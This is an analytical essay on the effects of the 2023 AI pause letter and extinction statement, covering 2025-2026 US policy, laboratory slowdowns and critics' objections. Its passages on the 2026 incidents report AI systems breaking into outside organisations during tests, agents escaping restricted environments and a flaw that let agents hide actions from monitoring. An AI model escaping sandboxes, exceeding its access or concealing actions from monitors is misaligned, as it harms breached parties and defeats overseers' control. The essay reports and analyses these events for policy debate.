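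The moratorium that Congress voted on in 2025 would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The size of the Senate vote suggests that the White House's dislike of AI safety campaigners did not mean there was wide support for leaving AI companies alone.

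The administration partly reversed its position in 2026. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's decision in April to limit the release of Mythos alarmed some federal officials. On 2 June Trump signed an order that asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* describes a classified test of a model's hacking abilities, after which the National Security Agency decides whether to treat the model as a "covered frontier model". The order expressly rules out compulsory licences.

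Trump had been about to sign a nearly identical draft in May and had already invited company heads to the signing. He cancelled the signing after what Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls an overnight pressure campaign by Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had left his White House post. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Musk, who had signed FLI's call for a moratorium in 2023, now opposed a voluntary review. The episode makes it unlikely that the 2023 campaign influenced the White House in June. The officials who revived the order were worried about hacking, and its association with "doomers" was one obstacle they had to overcome.

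### A ban on superintelligence, then a letter from the laboratories

FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban, came out in October 2025, the same month as Sacks's attack on Anthropic. Soon after the launch, the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that the statement had more than 50,000 signatures. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama.

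Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis had signed the extinction statement but did not sign this one, which called for a ban on what their companies were trying to build. No government adopted the ban. FLI had gathered signatures from a politically broader coalition than in 2023, but it still had no way to turn that support into a decision by the companies or the White House.

Senior employees of the largest AI and technology firms signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to slow AI development so that safety and security measures could catch up, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Few people inside these companies had signed the pause letter. This time, Altman and other industry leaders said they supported pacing the advance of AI, as CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call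 for a slowdown in AI development* (2026) reports.

Altman could accept this letter more easily because it asked for a slower pace, not a halt, and because it appealed to the government, which could slow every American company at once, so no firm would lose ground by agreeing. His response gives some support to FLI's old argument about the fear of falling behind. But Altman had another reason to look cautious. Eight days before the letter made the news, OpenAI had admitted that during a test its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

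KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its systems had hacked three organisations, that Meta reported a similar breach on 5 August, and that Google acknowledged in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Amodei (2026) then called for restraint himself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying he had become convinced over the previous few months that investing in safety was not enough without slower progress in capabilities. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer.

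The White House responded with another set of promises, a voluntary safety agreement with no means of enforcement. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, joined it in late September. In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, replied that voluntary measures were not enough. Their open letter, as reported by the Russian site iXBT in *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), called for an international oversight body. It also called for cutting models off from outside networks during tests, supervising those tests independently, and recording serious security incidents in a register that would eventually be public.

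These demands are much easier to carry out than a pause, and each addresses something that had gone wrong that summer. Officials were still unmoved or noncommittal. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, thought the AI Act already gave enough protection, while Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing an international council on technological stability. Yann LeCun did not sign this letter either. He regarded the incidents as engineering failures, not evidence of an existential threat.

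American politics may matter more than any of these letters. Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections of November 2026, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that some lawmakers are discussing a dedicated Senate committee on AI. Trump still opposes broad restrictions. A campaign poll of 6,799 likely voters in contested seats found that supporters of both parties strongly preferred guardrails to either a ban or no regulation, though Transformer reported the poll with a warning about its sponsor. A new Congress could therefore take up audits and testing without acting on FLI's original demand for a pause.

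### The training pauses of 2026

Two companies did stop training in 2026. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments to find weak points. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with one another across barriers. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, about a sixteenth of the six months FLI had asked for in 2023.

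Outside experts played some part in this, as FLI had wanted. On 22 October the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. An auditor with legal powers could have insisted on checking them.

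On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The announcement followed a summer and autumn of security incidents, including Anthropic's own, but he said publicly that no specific incident or concern had caused the delay. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes his argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. He might extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10 per cent that day after falling the week before, so investors did not obviously punish the company for waiting.

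Little evidence connects either decision with the 2023 letter. OpenAI had an immediate reason to stop and would presumably have done so even if FLI had never published anything. Amodei explicitly rejected the older demand, writing that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. The clearest connection is in Ortutay's report for the Associated Press, where she wrote that watchdogs had been urging the industry to slow down "for years" and hyperlinked those two words to FLI's letter.

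The proposals that accompanied the delay resemble the letter more than the delay does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside bodies, and for evaluators inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. He also wanted the government to be able to block the training or deployment of models that passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. FLI had asked for audits, oversight and, if developers did not pause voluntarily, a moratorium. Amodei went beyond the letter by asking Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train the next ones, a rule aimed at self-improving AI.

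He also backed three export bills meant to slow China. One would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad, and another would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. FLI had asked in 2023 for the tracking of "large pools of computational capability", but for a different purpose from Amodei's. Lawmakers were still negotiating over the bills at the end of November.

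A week before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a proposal closer to the pause letter. He wanted all developers to commit to common limits that they would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The limits might be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. A model that typically gives the right token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of eight, and better models have lower perplexity.

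Perplexity is closely related to the loss that OpenAI had forecast for GPT-4 before training it, so a company could estimate in advance whether a planned run would cross the limit. Perplexity also has an advantage over operation counts, because developers keep learning to get better models from the same amount of computing. But later training with rewards can give a model new skills without making it better at predicting text, which is perhaps why Pachocki mentioned other measurements. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect. Altman endorsed the idea, and later that month he and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

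OpenAI's leaders have accepted limits in principle since 2023, so this is not a late conversion to FLI's view. In May 2023, two months after the letter, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI's abilities grew each year. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that they wanted democratic decisions about the limits of such systems but warned against applying similar standards to technology far below that level. OpenAI's leaders have usually proposed limits for systems more advanced than the one they were about to train, and it is not yet clear from Pachocki's proposal whether this has changed.

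People who wanted a pause in 2023 were not satisfied. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's claim that it leads rivals in a "race to the top" on safety, because leading them requires the company to race towards superintelligence and encourages others to follow. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the essay but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down only in the United States would not give enough time. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international agreement. The pause would gain time and show China that the offer was serious. He would resume only if China seemed determined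 to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

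## Objections about priorities, company interests and who was heard

Mowshowitz and Lifland both take the danger seriously and fault the AI companies for doing too little about it. Many people who objected to the two texts in 2023 thought instead that FLI and CAIS had chosen the wrong danger, helped the wrong people to be heard, or both.

### Extinction and present harms

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell warned about large language models in a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which FLI cited in its letter. They replied to the letter on 31 March 2023. They agreed with several of its recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. But they found these "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype".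 In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, they traced the harms of AI to the people and corporations who deploy it. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

Gebru and her co-authors also called FLI a "longtermist organization" (quoted in Axbom, 2023). Longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future. If trillions of future lives count, even a small chance of extinction outweighs almost any harm to people alive today, and Gebru and her co-authors distrusted such priorities. But a signatory didn't have to be a longtermist, because someone who cares only about people alive today also has enough reason to fear an event that would kill them all.

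Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more detailed case in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They accepted that misinformation, lost work and safety were among the main risks of AI, but argued that FLI had chosen a speculative version of each over one that was already hurting people. FLI feared a flood of machine-made propaganda, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought that propagandists find it harder to spread lies than to write them, and worried more about people who trust a chatbot's mistakes. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them. On work, they pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment and to workers who earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic material out of ChatGPT, whereas FLI had asked whether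 to automate all jobs. They focused on security rather than a loss of control over civilisation, because attackers could already trick chatbots into leaking confidential details.

A pause would not have helped with any of this, because the models responsible were already in use. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred product safety and consumer protection rules, which could differ between a search engine and a medical tool. Their emphasis on security looks well judged now, but their distinction between security and loss of control has become less clear. In 2026, AI systems from several companies broke into outside organisations during tests, without any outside attacker having hijacked them. These were present harms of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor cared about.

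Critics repeated the objection when CAIS published the extinction statement. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that the greatest risks of a technology have historically come from the people who control it. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, told Wong for *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR* (2023) that the "sci-fi narrative" distracted people from problems they could start working on today. Alex Hanna and Bender listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography among these problems in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. In October, Human Rights Watch and 86 other groups asked Congress to put the current effects of AI first (Human Rights Watch, *US: Congress must regulate artificial intelligence to protect rights*, 2023).

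Much of this dispute depends on how likely people think extinction is. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, argues that the two sides would not disagree about distraction if they agreed about the risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial against "doomsday" talk, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. The critics can answer that nobody has a sound way to estimate that probability.

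Dan Hendrycks of CAIS replied that society could manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" of AI while starting to address possible future catastrophes. PBS reported that he compared the signatories to nuclear scientists who urged caution in the 1930s, before anyone had built a bomb. A country can do both, as he said, but that doesn't settle his critics' question about how ministers and legislators would use the limited time they had for AI.

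Brauner and Chan, doctoral researchers who had volunteered on the extinction statement, gave a fuller answer in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They argued that present and future harms share causes. One is that developers cannot reliably make a system do what they intend. A US health-care algorithm was supposed to allocate care by need but used past spending to measure it. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. A more powerful system with a badly specified goal could do much more harm. The other cause is competition with little accountability. Brauner and Chan saw this in Microsoft's hurried release of its Bing chatbot and in the Dutch tax authority's use of AI risk profiles, which led it to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of families of fraud.

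The argument works well for some remedies, such as outside audits, which can uncover both bias and an ability to evade monitoring. It works less well for others, as Brauner and Chan partly concede. For example, a regulator who makes a bank correct a biased lending model does not reduce the risk of another system escaping human control.

### Testing for distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 4,800 Americans.

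Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the tone the same across groups, Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

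The table shows how much reading the existential headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the dozens of hypotheses the researchers tested.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
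| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. The headlines did make people think AI was more capable of existential harm, but every group in Study 3 still rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

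This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that readers who worry about extinction stop worrying about bias. The experiments could not test whether one subject crowds out another, because participants could give both kinds of harm the top score. An editor who runs a front-page story on extinction has to leave something else off the page. Participants also read only a handful of headlines, about a year after CAIS had made the subject familiar.

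They were not officials either. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), raises this limitation and argues that the study leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, finds gaps in the objection. One version holds that talk of extinction increased hype and investment, which drew attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused the investment and the fear separately, and it isn't obvious that more investment makes officials neglect discrimination.

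Nobody has measured how officials divided their time. The AI Now Institute wrote in 2025 that existential concerns had "often eclipsed" the material harms of corporate AI in policy fights. It cited Vice-President Kamala Harris, who gave a speech in London during the Bletchley summit about harms that "to many people, also feel existential". Her speech supports AI Now's account of the British agenda, but also shows that she had not been distracted from those harms. AI Now calls Biden's executive order a bright spot for accountability, and the senators who heard three experts discuss catastrophe in July 2023 asked mostly about elections, scams and monopolies. A House of Lords committee later judged the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?*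 recounts.

Britain is the strongest case for the objection, since Sunak devoted his summit to frontier AI. Even there, his government had decided against new laws on ordinary uses of AI before the pause letter reached the news. Fear of extinction may have taken up ministers' time in the autumn of 2023, but it did not displace a bill on discrimination or workers' rights, because ministers had not planned one.

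### Company interests

Technology columnist Brian Merchant argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023) that an executive would keep telling the public how frightening his own product was because this helped sell it. He thought curious people would try software that might "unravel the world" and, more importantly, corporate customers would sign contracts for fear that their rivals would get it first. Merchant drew on the historian David Noble, who had found that managers automated factories in the 1970s and 1980s largely from a fear of missing out.

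Merchant wrote this two days after the pause letter reached the news, but his evidence came from OpenAI, whose leaders had not signed it. Critics of the letter itself suspected the opposite motive. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, objected that a halt to anything more powerful than GPT-4 would hold OpenAI back while other companies, including the employers of many signatories, caught up. This suspicion fits Elon Musk, who was founding a competitor at the time. It does not explain why professors such as Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio signed, or why the other laboratories, which would have gained time to catch up, did not.

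Merchant's argument fits the extinction statement better, because company heads signed it. Bender told Wong that talk of extinction "makes the product seem more powerful". Albert Fox Cahn, who campaigns against mass surveillance, called it "really sophisticated PR" from a company going full speed ahead. Other critics thought the companies wanted to write the rules. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, described calls for a new AI agency as "an attempt at regulatory sabotage", since the companies would shape the agency and weaken it. Several of the critics whom Wong interviewed preferred existing laws on civil rights and consumer protection, which already had enforcers. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called CAIS's funding opaque and speculated that its campaign might be linked to executives' calls for regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent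 AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). Open Philanthropy had, however, published its grants to CAIS. The newspaper also recalled that social media companies such as Facebook had asked for regulation and were then included when the laws were written.

Brauner and Chan answered that most signatories, themselves included, were academics who did not work for industry. Newspaper headlines featured the executives instead. The marketing theory does not explain why the academics signed.

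The journalist Garrison Lovely tested the theory in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, reasoning that if fear of extinction helped the industry, its richest companies should have spread it. Instead, Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the danger overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, perhaps the company that had gained most from the AI boom, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company whom Lovely found stating the risk outright. This is not quite a fair test of the theory, because a start-up that needs investors may benefit from awe at AI's power in a way that Amazon does not.

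In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman made the remark about the threat from superhuman machine intelligence that Blumenthal later read out in the Senate. The date suggests that Altman believed it, or at least that he did not invent it to sell ChatGPT. A commenter on Lovely's essay proposed instead that Altman had talked up the danger to win support for OpenAI and played it down once safety became a commercial burden. Lovely largely agreed that this was possible, though he guessed that Altman had been sincere in 2015. Both readings fit Altman's public statements, and outsiders cannot tell which is right.

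The companies' lobbying record is easier to judge. Days after asking the Senate for regulation in May 2023, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if its rules were too strict, then said the company had no plans to leave. AI Now points out that OpenAI was opposing California's SB 1047 within fifteen months of his testimony. Anthropic, which had a stronger reputation for caution, wrote only that the amended bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs.

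This record counts against the idea that the companies wanted tough rules to shut out smaller competitors, since they opposed such rules when a legislature proposed them. It also supports Bender's suspicion that they welcomed regulation mainly while it was vague. AI Now describes a less obvious form of capture, in which governments adopted voluntary tests and developed their standards with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI. This criticism has some merit because the British institute can examine new models only if their developers let it. But the companies had that influence because they owned the models, and would have had it without signing anything.

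By 2026 some AI executives found alarm inconvenient. After an attack on his home, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", but Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that he and other company heads had spent a decade talking about AI in existential terms. Gizmodo's *The AI doomers who are playing with fire* makes a similar complaint about Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief. The older suspicion that companies use warnings as advertising also persists. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, accuses Anthropic of "doom trolling" for publishing a report on AI that improves itself. No statement can solve the trust problem of a company whose warnings and reassurances both look self-interested, which is a good reason to rely on the signatories with less to gain.

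### Who was in the room

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, campaigners published an open letter to Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reports that more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners backed it. They included human rights groups, trade unions, Mozilla, academics and members of the House of Lords. The letter, as quoted in the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, said that "the communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised by the Summit" and called civil society's involvement "selective and limited".

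The signatories linked this exclusion to the summit's subject. In a passage published by UNI Global Union, an international trade union federation, they described a closed-door event "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the same corporations that wanted to shape the rules. A warehouse worker whose employer uses software to set her shifts knows things about AI that a machine-learning professor does not, but that knowledge has little bearing on whether a future model might escape control. Once the government had chosen frontier AI as the summit's topic, it could leave out her union and still claim to have invited the relevant experts.

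Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reported that Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative, said the summit had only about 100 places because the venue was small. The venue's size does not explain how attendees were chosen. *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home*, by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, mentions "very few selected representatives from civil society" at the main discussions.

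The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* reports that people who feared extinction dominated some of the summit's discussions but by no means all, and that Meta sent many representatives to argue for a much more optimistic view. The open letter may have encouraged the organisers to mention bias and privacy in the declaration, but it came only two days before the meeting.

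Others had made the same complaint about the two texts. In June, the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that fear of extinction let a "homogeneous group" of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. It quoted a critic who thought such letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute joined the criticism that month in *New Scientist*. CAIS's list did include philosophers, lawyers and pandemic specialists, but it had no obvious place for tenants' organisers or content moderators.

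The evidence from Britain supports this objection. CAIS became a partner of the government's taskforce, and company heads met the prime minister, while unions and rights groups had to write him an open letter. The government chose whom to invite, though, and neither FLI nor CAIS could have added a trade unionist. The objection is weaker in Washington, where Chuck Schumer's forums included trade unionists and civil-rights advocates as well as signatories.

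### Asking for too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the pause letter because, as he wrote in Time, he thought FLI had understated the danger and asked for too little to prevent it. He thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but he wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his plan, governments would shut down the largest computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as training methods improved. They would also track AI chip sales and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

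He argued that engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. He expected that a superhuman AI's first serious failure would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. Researchers had taken more than sixty years to get AI to where it was in 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe might well take half as long, so he considered six months far too short.

Whether Yudkowsky is right depends on how dangerous such systems would be, and events since 2023 cannot settle that. FLI has moved towards his position, calling in 2025 for a ban on superintelligence with no fixed end date. If FLI had made his case in March 2023, it would probably have lost many of the experts who made the letter famous, because a large majority of those Struckman and Kupiec interviewed did not share even the letter's milder apocalyptic fears. Yudkowsky's talk of air strikes also gave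 opponents a phrase to use against people who wanted only better testing.

He and Nate Soares have since applied the argument to the companies. On their book's website, in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, they caution governments against any plan that needs Altman's agreement, because the right plans are probably ones that company heads will "vociferously object to". By that standard, the extinction statement was suspect from the start, because three of the most important company heads had signed it.

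Critics of the industry started from the opposite position and reached a similar conclusion. The writer of fromjason.xyz, a personal website, joked that anyone would sign a sentence against human extinction from any cause. The writer argued that because CAIS's statement gave no date, mechanism or remedy, company heads could make it mean "whatever they need it to be in the moment". They could use it, for example, to argue for laws that would leave the most powerful models in a few billionaires' hands. Altman, for one, was already proposing an international regulator like the UN's nuclear agency.

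CAIS left remedies out of its statement to win more signatures, but its supporters had some. Brauner and Chan called for government monitoring of large uses of computing power, independent audits backed by a standards body, human oversight of critical decisions, and more spending on safety and less on making models smarter. CAIS could have published such a list separately on the same day, naming the signatories who agreed with it. Reporters could then have asked Altman, Hassabis and Amodei about each item.

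Politicians such as Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen linked the extinction statement to their own policies, and no signatory could have accused them of ignoring what it asked for.
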